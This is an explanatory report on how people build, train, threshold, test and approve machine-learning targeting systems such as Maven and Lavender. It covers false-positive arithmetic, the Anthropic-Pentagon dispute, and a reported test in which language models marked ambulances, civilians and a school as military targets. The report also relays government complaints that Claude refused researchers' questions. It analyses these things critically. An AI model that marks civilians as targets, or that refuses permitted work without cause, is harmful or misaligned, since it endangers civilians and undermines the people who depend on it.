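# Human specialists and machine-learning targeting: who builds, tests, approves and overrides

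## How does machine learning find military targets, and where do people come in?

Military targeting is how an armed force chooses what to attack, picks a weapon, gets permission, strikes, and checks the result. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns patterns from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Since about 2017, armed forces have used it to search more pictures and records than any staff could read. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and several Chinese experiments alongside the best-known American case, the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that has studied Maven closely.

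The militaries that use these systems give assurances about human control. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Israel's military likewise maintains that a person must approve every lethal action. How much these assurances mean depends on which people decide, when, and with what information, so it helps to begin with who did the work before the software was introduced.

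### From a commander's aim to a strike

A study guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff describes the American targeting cycle, the steps by which a force finds, identifies, approves, strikes and assesses a target. The cycle starts with the commander's objectives. The force then develops and ranks targets and analyzes which weapons could be suitable. After the commander decides, the force carries out the mission and assesses the damage.

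When a commander wants to stop rocket fire on a port, that aim determines what the staff look for, even before anyone has picked a target. An imagery analyst searches satellite pictures and drone video and reports a launcher at a given place and time. A target developer then documents what the object is, what it does for the enemy, exactly where it is, what else is on the site, and how it ranks against other possible targets. Other intelligence staff verify the facts, and someone must check the site against the no-strike list of places, such as hospitals and schools, that the force must not attack.

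That comparison is not fully automatic. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air headquarters that keep their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with copies at different commands that no longer match. They warn that staff working from an old copy can strike a site that a colleague has already moved to the no-strike list.

Planners then match a weapon to the launcher, and a collateral-damage analyst estimates what the blast would do to the people and buildings around it. The estimate may lead them to choose a smaller bomb, strike at a different time, or refer the request to a more senior officer. A military lawyer serving as legal adviser gives an opinion on whether the launcher is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. The approving officer, a commander or delegate with the legal authority to order the strike, then approves,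 rejects or postpones it. The crew flying the mission can still break off the attack if, for example, a bus pulls into the farmyard. Analysts study new images afterwards, and their findings inform the next round of targeting.

For planned air strikes, the whole sequence takes 72 hours, including about 24 to develop and nominate targets. When a target appears without warning, the same people work through the same questions, but each may have minutes for a question instead of a day. A small number of aircraft are held ready for these targets.

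### How Maven began and what its users see

The American programme began because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The explainer cites an executive at Maxar, a commercial satellite company, who estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery.

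In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that created Project Maven and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, in charge. According to the Carnegie Endowment's interview with Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, the team wanted to start with something tangible and chose to classify objects in drone footage because AI at the time was suited to it. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a company that combines large sets of data, took over as the main industry partner.

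The 18th Airborne Corps, an army headquarters in North Carolina that deploys at short notice, moved the technology from surveillance to firing weapons. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) relays an account of a test there in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite images and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers looked at the same images and agreed, and the system then messaged a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the test did not go especially well, but the Corps continued the work through an exercise series named Scarlet Dragon, with engineers reworking the software every 90 days. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 companies in the effort, though interviewees said the true number might be 70.

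"Maven" now refers to both a Pentagon programme and a software platform. Project Maven, the programme, includes models that recognise objects in imagery. Maven Smart System, the platform, is built largely on Palantir's software and shows people the output of those models along with much other information. Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in industry told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. The data sources include drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and documents.

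One map shows all of this. When a model finds a possible target in a satellite or drone feed, a yellow box appears around it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detection, compares the aircraft or launchers in the area by time to strike, distance and fuel, chooses one, orders the strike, and watches the result through the same feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this once took eight or nine separate systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. Cukor recalls that 97 percent of the time went on getting the data together and 3 percent on analysing it.

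Control of the platform has moved between Pentagon offices. The defence intelligence office ran Project Maven first. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, produced the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight of the platform to move wholly to the Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days and directed that it become a program of record, meaning a permanent line in the budget. That April, a DefenseScoop headline described the transition timeline as "aggressive", as reproduced in CSET's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

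Manson told Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that every US combatant command now uses the system. The number of users is less certain. Officials reported more than 20,000 in May 2025, and CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Independent checks on such figures are scarce, partly because the project, as Lawfare notes, has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests.

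### Four jobs for the software

Detecting objects in imagery is the oldest of these jobs. Engineers train a model on a very large number of images in which people have marked the tanks, ships or launchers, and the model learns to mark similar shapes in new images. A detection only indicates what an object looks like. In the 2020 test, the program correctly detected a tank, but the tank was scrap. The target developer and the lawyer must still judge whether an object is a lawful target.

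Systems that score people rely on much more indirect evidence. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Israel's Lavender as a database that gives individuals a risk score based on patterns of phone calls and messaging, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, then ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Its companion, Gospel, uses drone footage, intercepts and surveillance data to propose buildings and other infrastructure as targets. Israel has played such tools down as little more than a glorified spreadsheet. Scores for people are harder to review than a tank detector's output, because a person can see in a picture that the "tank" is a lorry but cannot see membership of an armed group in a list of phone calls.

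Matching weapons to targets comes later in the cycle. Maven has an algorithm that proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could carry out a given strike. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who are enthusiastic about this kind of software, expect computers to be good at allocating aircraft and sorties among hundreds of targets, which resembles the scheduling that FedEx or Amazon does daily. But they would leave experienced people to decide which weapon a particular target needs and how to deliver it, because they doubt that the tools could do this reliably.

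The newest machine-learning tools in use are large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, which learn from huge bodies of text. In Maven they let an analyst ask questions in plain English, work through uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and draft possible courses of action. Anthropic's Claude was the first model used this way. In 2026 the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which obliges vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products, and Anthropic went to court. CSIS could not establish which model would replace it. A fault particular to language models is that they can state things that appear in none of the documents. An analyst can see when a yellow box is in the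 wrong place, but a fluent summary gives no such cue when it leaves out one report or invents another.

### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Detectors and scoring systems attach a confidence score to each guess. Someone sets a threshold, and any guess that scores above it becomes a nomination, meaning a target proposed for approval.

In an invented example, a satellite picture shows 1,000 vehicles in a valley, of which 20 are rocket launchers and the rest are farm lorries, buses and cars. The model gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 and nominates those that score above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, it nominates 16 launchers and 4 lorries. The lorries are false positives, meaning they were wrongly marked as lawful targets. Precision, the share of nominations that are correct, is 80 percent, and the model misses 4 launchers. With the threshold at 0.5, it nominates 60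 vehicles and catches 19 launchers, but the other 41 vehicles are harmless, so precision falls below a third. Lowering the threshold generally catches more targets but adds false positives. People choose the threshold before any particular target exists, and their choice determines how many false positives reach the reviewer.

A score of 0.9 also does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance of being right. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco caution that classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence, and that operators generally lack tools to warn them when this happens. The problem gets worse when conditions differ from those in the training images, such as when a model trained on tanks in European winters has to find them in a desert.

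### What the speed claims rest on

The arguments for Maven are mostly about time and staff, and some are strong. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said his people often left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Software that processes footage nobody would otherwise have watched is useful, and it could as easily turn up a reason to hold fire as to shoot.

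CSIS credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. That February, a strike in the same campaign hit a school in the town of Minab. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration that AI helped the military send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. An unnamed official quoted in Manson's book says language models added a fivefold gain in speed to the tenfold gain from computer vision. A force can develop and check fixed targets long before a war and then hit them all at once, so the average of one target every 86 seconds on the first day does not show how long anyone spent deciding. The figures also do not show how many targets were prepared in advance and how many came up on the day.

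The most quoted claim is an older one by Probasco, who wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". The corps did so with roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell had more than 2,000. CSIS repeats the passage as the most striking public measure of the system's gains. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco use "20 do the work of 2,000" as a benchmark for what AI might do for ammunition supply and air planning.

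The evidence for this comparison is weaker than its wide repetition suggests. Probasco's paper gives no reference for it and does not define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes from sighting to shot, or something else. The paper describes how the army and its contractors got the system built, and it deliberately leaves out operational detail. It came out of an agreement between CSET, the Corps and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, under which the Corps shared data from the system and opened its training events to the researchers. The comparison therefore probably rests on real data, but readers cannot inspect that data, and it came from the unit that the comparison flatters. The 2026 paper dates the result to 2022 and cites only the 2024 paper for it, while CSIS places it in exercises in 2023 and 2024.

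The two groups also did different work, since one supported an invasion and the other took part in exercises that end with live fire at practice targets. The head counts may not be comparable either. "More than two thousand" could include everyone who fed information to the 2003 cell, while the count of 20 excludes the Palantir engineers whom Probasco's team watched working beside the soldiers, and the staff of the 21 or more companies behind the software. Some of the labour has gone for good, chiefly the copying and collating that Cukor complained of, and some has moved to people far from the targeting cell who decide months ahead what its screens will show.

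The comparison gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether a small cell that keeps pace with a large one is better or worse at rejecting bad targets. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but supports this with speeds and head counts. According to Probasco, the army hopes firing units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If all 20 people in such a cell did nothing but decide, and only one of them looked at each target, each would have 72 seconds per target.

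### Decision support, autonomous weapons, and the loop

Maven is a decision-support system that proposes and ranks targets, and it passes a firing order to the guns only after a person approves. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. The Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to operate this way since the 1980s, engaging incoming missiles by themselves when their operators switch that mode on. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the process of finding and striking targets or controls it, and whether commanders keep "appropriate human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses similar wording.

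The boundary is less clear in the field than on paper. Wood and colleagues describe "last mile" autonomy, in which a person picks the target and launches the weapon but software can finish the attack if jamming cuts the link. TAF Drones, a Ukrainian firm, sells a module for this. A South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, can lock on to fixed targets without its operator in an emergency, after training on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues note that this is less than ten hours of cinema film. They also argue that the main worry with limited autonomy is whether the weapon is reliable, while software that nominates targets adds the worry that people will let it judge who may be killed, even though they formally keep the decision.

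A second pair of terms describes what happens when the person does nothing. A system with a human in the loop does not strike until someone approves, while a system with a human on the loop strikes unless someone stops it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that the person on the loop may have only a short time to veto a strike. She also notes that in-the-loop control covers both considering a specific target before the attack and choosing from a list of targets. These two practices may require quite different knowledge from the operator.

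Bode's larger objection is that a person placed at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control, and that focusing on the final approval draws attention away from earlier stages such as preparing the data. She says decision-support software can describe, by collecting and displaying sensor data; predict, by estimating what is likely to happen from past patterns; or prescribe, by recommending a course of action. An approving officer who uses Maven only as a map still has to work out which objects matter and why, whereas one who receives a ranked list with an aircraft already paired to each entry has to look for reasons to reject what the software recommends.

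"A human decides" is true of both officers, and also of a commander who sets a threshold and a list of permitted target types in the morning and approves the results in batches. These arrangements differ in how much of the question the person answers, whether they have any evidence that did not come through the same software, how long they have to decide, and the consequences of refusing. Probasco found soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps who noticed that an algorithm's accuracy had fallen and switched it off. They could do that because they had another way of knowing what was in the picture, and because the Corps wanted to hear about such problems.

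## What do specialists decide when they build and train a targeting model?

An operator can switch off a failing algorithm, but specialists decided earlier what the model should look for, which pictures or records it learns from, how to label each example, and how high a score must be before a vehicle or a name appears on a screen. Some of these specialists are in the military, and many work for contractors. The makers of language models work for companies that sell the same product to students and banks.

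### Defining the target

Even for a tank detector, someone has to decide whether the label "tank" covers scrap like the tank in the 2020 test, a museum piece, an inflatable decoy or a tank on a railway wagon.

Specialists who build a system that scores people must define the target class themselves, because images can't show who belongs to it. For a list of Hamas fighters, they must decide whether the class covers only the armed wing or everyone in the organisation, which also governed Gaza and so employed police officers, clerks and rescue crews. Fortune (2024), summarising an investigation that drew on several sources inside Israeli intelligence, reports that the training data for Lavender included some Palestinian civil defence workers alongside known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A model trained on that mix will flag people who live like rescue workers as well as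 people who live like fighters, as a result of its training data rather than a malfunction.

Human Rights Watch (2024) analysed four Israeli digital tools using public statements, press reports and material that the military had put online, and is concerned about where such definitions come from. In the West Bank, the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people for mere membership. If definitions that broad entered a training set, the model would use them to nominate targets. Human Rights Watch presents this as a risk and does not claim to have found those definitions in Lavender.

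Gospel, the companion system for buildings, has several categories of target, according to press accounts collected by Human Rights Watch. They include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets". Power targets are civilian structures, and intelligence analysts told reporters that the military attacked them to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas. The objection to bombing these buildings would be just as strong if the software identified every one of them correctly.

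### Choosing the data

A scoring model works from features, which are measurable facts that someone has chosen to compute for everybody, such as how many calls a phone makes and to which numbers. The best public evidence on Israel's choice of features is a 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) identified as the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The book argues for a machine that would process huge amounts of data to generate thousands of potential targets. Human Rights Watch found that the book's signs of suspicion include changing address, repeatedly changing phones and sharing a chat group with a suspected militant.

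Each of these signs has innocent explanations, which become more common in war. A family that flees from one shelter to the next changes address every few weeks, and people swap phones when networks fail or batteries die. A feature that distinguished militants in 2021 may have described much of Gaza's population by the end of 2023.

People who build systems to analyse intercepted speech need to know the slang. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Washington Post, reported that Hamas operatives used "batikh", Arabic for watermelon, as code for a bomb. An internal audit found that the Israeli system could not distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit, and that it had trouble with other key words too. The audit counts in favour of specialist review, since people inside the organisation found the fault, but the fault had already reached a working system.

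Data can be out of date. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch searched the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website and found population figures for each of the 620 blocks into which the military had divided Gaza. The figures matched a census about ten years old. They appeared to be meant for tracking evacuations and estimating how many civilians an attack would harm, although Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used them. If planners did use them, whoever chose that census affected every estimate based on it, including those for blocks where displaced families had doubled the population.

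### Labelling

Imagery models depend on annotators, who draw boxes around objects in pictures and pick each object's name from a list. In the United States, contractors do much of this work. In September 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) invited bids for a labelling contract named Sequoia, worth up to $708 million over a maximum of seven years. NGA (2024) described it as the agency's largest labelling effort to date and said its uses included Maven's computer-vision models, which rely heavily on good labels. A year later the agency chose Enabled Intelligence, which Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) describes as a five-year-old company. According to Breaking Defense, the job is to help software tell objects apart, for example by teaching it to find targets of interest in satellite imagery.

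Annotators make a great many small judgments, such as whether a grey rectangle under trees is a launcher or a lorry with a tarpaulin. If the labelling guide has no "cannot tell" option, their guesses enter the training set with nothing to distinguish them from confident labels. Checkers who follow the same guide tend to guess the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems. The full terms of Sequoia are on a classified site, so outsiders cannot judge how the contractor handles doubtful cases or how often its annotators disagree.

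Companies that sell finished detections to the government also make some of these judgments. NGA (2024) announced the same month that ten companies, including Airbus and Booz Allen Hamilton, would sell it computer-vision and analysis services under Luno A, a $290 million contract. An analyst who uses a purchased detection relies on the seller's definitions and labels.

Labelling continues after a model enters service. CSIS notes that Maven Smart System lets users validate the labels that its detectors produce. If engineers later train on those validated labels, the analysts who checked them become annotators, and labels they confirmed in a hurry at the end of a shift will count as correct in training the next version.

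### Learning from a few confirmed cases

An annotator cannot tell from a photograph whether a man belongs to an armed group. In February 2023, at a conference at Tel Aviv University, the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, identified as Colonel Yoav, described a system his unit had built to get around this problem. It starts from a list of previously incriminated people and finds others like them. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him as saying that the system does in seconds what used to take hundreds of investigators weeks. The unit had used it in the 2021 fighting in Gaza to identify commanders of Hamas missile units, among others.

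Human Rights Watch identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples of each class, such as launchers and lorries. Here the builders have some confirmed positives and a large population whose status is uncertain.

An invented territory shows the steps. It has 1,000,000 people, of whom 10,000 are fighters, and intelligence officers have confirmed 500 of those. Engineers first compute the same features for everyone. They then train a model to tell the 500 from the other 999,500, treating the rest as non-fighters for the time being, although 9,500 of them are fighters. The score that results is the chance that a person with given features is *on the list*, which is a different thing from the chance that the person is a fighter. The two are connected:

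chance of being on the list = chance of being a fighter × chance that a fighter is on the list

One fighter in twenty is on the list, so the last term is 0.05. A person whose data fit only fighters would score at most 0.05, and a person who scores 0.02 has a 40 percent chance of being a fighter (0.02 divided by 0.05). The engineers rank everyone, choose a cut-off and pass the names above it to analysts. The analysts reject some and confirm others, and their verdicts can become labels for the next round of training.

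Dividing by 0.05 works only if every fighter was equally likely to get on the list, whatever his features. But intelligence services tend to confirm commanders who talk a lot on the phone, or men in districts where they have informers. The model then learns to find people who resemble those the service has already identified. It may rank a shopkeeper whom several listed fighters ring every day above a fighter who never uses a phone.

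The lack of confirmed civilians also makes it harder to measure how many civilians the model wrongly flags, an error that could get them killed. Builders can hide some of the 500 during training and count how many the model recovers, which tells them what share of fighters it finds, or at least of the kind they already know about. To estimate the number of wrongly flagged civilians, they must investigate a sample of the flagged people or assume a figure for the total number of fighters.

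Analysts' corrections are of limited help because analysts only see names above the cut-off. They never label a fighter with a low score, so the model's miss goes unrecorded. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, reports no indication that the Israeli military had any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

Human Rights Watch concludes that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" and is not adequate for identifying lawful targets. That judgment is strongest when people are struck because of their ranking with little further checking, and weaker when investigators use the ranking only to decide whom to look at first, since they would have had to start somewhere. Colonel Yoav's comparison doesn't establish which of these happened. If the hundreds of investigators spent those weeks checking people as well as finding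 them, some of the time saved was time they would have spent checking.

Outsiders also disagree about what kind of system Lavender is. Human Rights Watch believes that the lecture described Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, while the military has acknowledged only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, describes a simpler system in which people declare in advance that "a Hamas member has X, Y and Z attributes" and the machine finds whoever fits. A lawyer could read that list and object to an attribute, but in the system the lecture described, the algorithm works out the pattern from examples people supply, so nobody has to write down what makes a person a suspect.

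### Who does the training

Unit 8200 trained its own models, though with a good deal of civilian expertise. It has also built a large language model from intercepted Palestinian communications, according to a Guardian investigation republished in the Irish Examiner as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*. "We had no clue how to train a foundation model," a former intelligence official said of the early attempts. A foundation model is a large general model that others can adapt. Officials asked OpenAI to run ChatGPT on the military's secure systems, without success, according to an extract at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The reservist call-up after 7 October 2023 then brought in officers who had built such models in the private sector, some of them at Google, Meta and Microsoft.

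Engineers who train a model choose how heavily to penalise a false alarm compared with a miss, and that choice raises or lowers the model's scores before anyone discusses a threshold. They also choose whether to train from scratch or adapt an existing model. Training from scratch is expensive, so engineers often use transfer learning, which takes a model trained on a large general dataset and adapts it with a smaller military one. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, warned that this changes only a small part of the network, so an enemy can download the public original, look for inputs that fool it, and expect many of them to fool the military version too. They thought that models built in secure settings might be much safer but would cost more. They also wanted every system to keep a record linking its inputs to its recommendations,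 so that investigators could trace errors.

### Setting the threshold

The trade-off between missing launchers and wrongly flagging lorries also applies to people. Suppose that in the invented territory, the model at a lenient setting finds 90 percent of the 10,000 fighters and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. At a strict setting, it finds 60 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

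| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters nominated | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Other people nominated | 19,800 | 990 |
| Total nominations | 28,800 | 6,990 |
| Precision | 31% | 86% |

An error rate of 2 percent, applied to 990,000 people, produces 19,800 false positives, more than twice the number of fighters found. Statisticians call the share of fighters in the population the base rate. When it is as low as 1 percent, a fairly good model can easily produce more false positives than correct identifications.

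Moving from the strict threshold to the lenient one adds 21,810 names, of which 3,000 are fighters. When an officer asks for more targets and gets a lower threshold, about six in seven of the added names are wrong, although about one in three names on the whole list is still correct.

The definition of the class also affects precision. Suppose the builders widen it from 10,000 fighters to 30,000 members of the organisation, and the model works equally well on the larger group. At the lenient setting it now nominates 27,000 members and 19,400 others, so precision rises from 31 to 58 percent even though the territory has no more fighters than before.

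Anyone who approves a model's error rate has to know what the rate is a percentage of. RUSI relays +972's claim that the Israeli military considered an apparent 10 percent misidentification rate for Lavender tolerable. If that means a tenth of the nominations are wrong, precision is 90 percent. If it means the model wrongly flags a tenth of all non-fighters, it would make 99,000 false nominations in the invented territory, and precision would fall to about 8 percent.

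According to reports cited by Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers set Lavender's threshold. An officer is the right kind of person to set it, if senior enough and shown a table like the one above. A data scientist can work out the trade-off but has no authority to decide how many civilians a force may put at risk to find another 3,000 fighters. A contractor has an interest in defending its product. The officer on shift is under pressure to produce targets, and lowering the threshold is the quickest way to do so. The commander who answers for the strikes should set the threshold in writing, with legal advice, before the operation starts.

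The US Navy has long had something similar for Aegis, its ship-borne air-defence system. Feldman and colleagues explain that before each deployment, a doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted crew reviews the coming mission and prepares packages of automatic and semi-automatic behaviour, which the captain can activate. Preparing several packages addresses the complaint that a fixed setting is too rigid for war. But Aegis mostly has to recognise incoming missiles and aircraft, and a board setting a threshold for targeting people would have much weaker evidence.

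Whoever is responsible for the threshold also has to say what it is for. A lenient cut-off may be reasonable for deciding whom to watch, since an error wastes an analyst's afternoon and intrudes on someone's privacy, but the same list is indefensible as a list of people to kill. The London Review of Books published the account of David, who volunteered for an Israeli surveillance unit after 7 October. He said that the unit became a targeting unit as soon as the war began, and that people it had been watching, many with no part in Hamas's military operations, became viable targets. This is one man's testimony, but it describes a change of purpose that testing the software would not reveal.

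### Language models and "any lawful use"

The developer of a large language model makes most of these choices before a headquarters receives it, including which training data to use and which requests the model should refuse. Officers can reword their questions, but they cannot inspect the labels and usually cannot adjust a threshold.

A November 2026 test shows how much the developer's choices matter. Vals AI, an American evaluation firm, gave commercial models computer-generated battlefield scenes and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 percent of responses to plain requests, and that in some scenes its boxes included ambulances, medical staff and civilians. Vals AI also used real satellite photographs of Minab, where the school stands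 beside a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of responses, double the rate of any other company's model, and OpenAI's three models never marked it.

The change over time is the more relevant result for anyone buying such a model. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 percent of satellite responses, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92 percent. Over the same period, the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44 percent to 13 percent. The researchers link Anthropic's rise to a rewritten statement of principles for Claude, published in January 2026, which is a plausible guess. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards. The results don't cover Maven's own detectors, which engineers train for the purpose. But a force that upgrades a general-purpose model may get very different targeting behaviour that no one in the chain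 of command chose.

Developers also write terms of use, and those terms caused the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Palantir had brought Claude to classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024, and a Pentagon contract followed in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which relies on press reports, says that Anthropic then asked how the department was using Claude, and that officials feared the company would try to limit some uses. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post based on the later court opinion, gives the dates that followed. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days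 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

The government's argument is about both authority and reliability. Todd Blanche of the Justice Department said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), lists the evidence about reliability: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, Anthropic had said that a potential operation would breach its terms, and officials feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission.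 Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the same case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, and calls the problem operational uncertainty.

Anthropic based its two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, on what it said current technology can do safely and reliably. Its legal argument is that the government punished a supplier for a contract disagreement. In its latest petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling against it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice Congress requires.

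The government's stronger argument is reliability, because a staff that plans around a model cannot have it refuse partway through. The evidence for this argument is modest, however. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. "Any lawful use" also doesn't address Anthropic's concern, since a use can be lawful in principle while the model is too unreliable for it. Where no statute applies, the limits are largely department policy, which the department can rewrite. The company's terms have the same defect, since a vendor can change them between operations. New Anthropic rules of 8 October 2026 bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control.

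OpenAI says its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The limits themselves therefore cannot explain the whole dispute. Part of the difference may lie in who decides whether a use violates those limits.

Two courts have reached opposite results under different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation, finding that it violated the First Amendment. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." The statute in that case concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation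 by two votes to one, under a 2018 law that covers risks from "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports the majority's view that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot access the model after delivery. The dissenting judge thought this law also requires malicious intent.

Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since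 2018.

The Pentagon kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, but by September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that 90 percent of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). On 20 November he said the department no longer used Claude for "war activities", in remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks in Claude's place.

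## How do specialists test a targeting model, and what can a test not show?

When a force swaps one model for another, as the Pentagon did with Claude in 2026, or when engineers retrain a tank detector, the force has to find out how the new model behaves. Testing has roughly five stages, though many models don't go through all of them. The people who run each stage differ in how much they want the model to pass.

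| Stage | Who does it | Independent of the builder? |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on held-out data | The engineers who trained the model, sometimes the agency that ordered it | Rarely, unless the buyer keeps its own test images |
| Field trials | Soldiers, usually with the company's engineers beside them | Partly, since the users often helped to shape the product |
| Operational testing | The test agencies of the army, navy and air force, overseen by a Pentagon office | Yes |
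| Accreditation | An official of the agency that will use or supply the model | Depends on whether that agency also built it |
| Monitoring in use | Analysts and engineers at the headquarters | Seldom |

### Held-out data

Engineers keep some of the labelled images out of training. After training, they compare the model's boxes on those images with the annotators' boxes. The comparison takes little time or effort, and engineers can repeat it for every new version.

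A test score is informative only if the test images are new to the model. Consecutive frames of drone video are almost identical, so if engineers split frames at random between the training and test sets, the model can score well by memorising the same lorry on the same road a second earlier. Careful teams therefore reserve whole flights or whole regions for testing. An engineer who scores 40 versions on the same test images and keeps the best has also partly selected for luck. The same annotators usually labelled both sets, so any mistake they make consistently will count as a correct answer.

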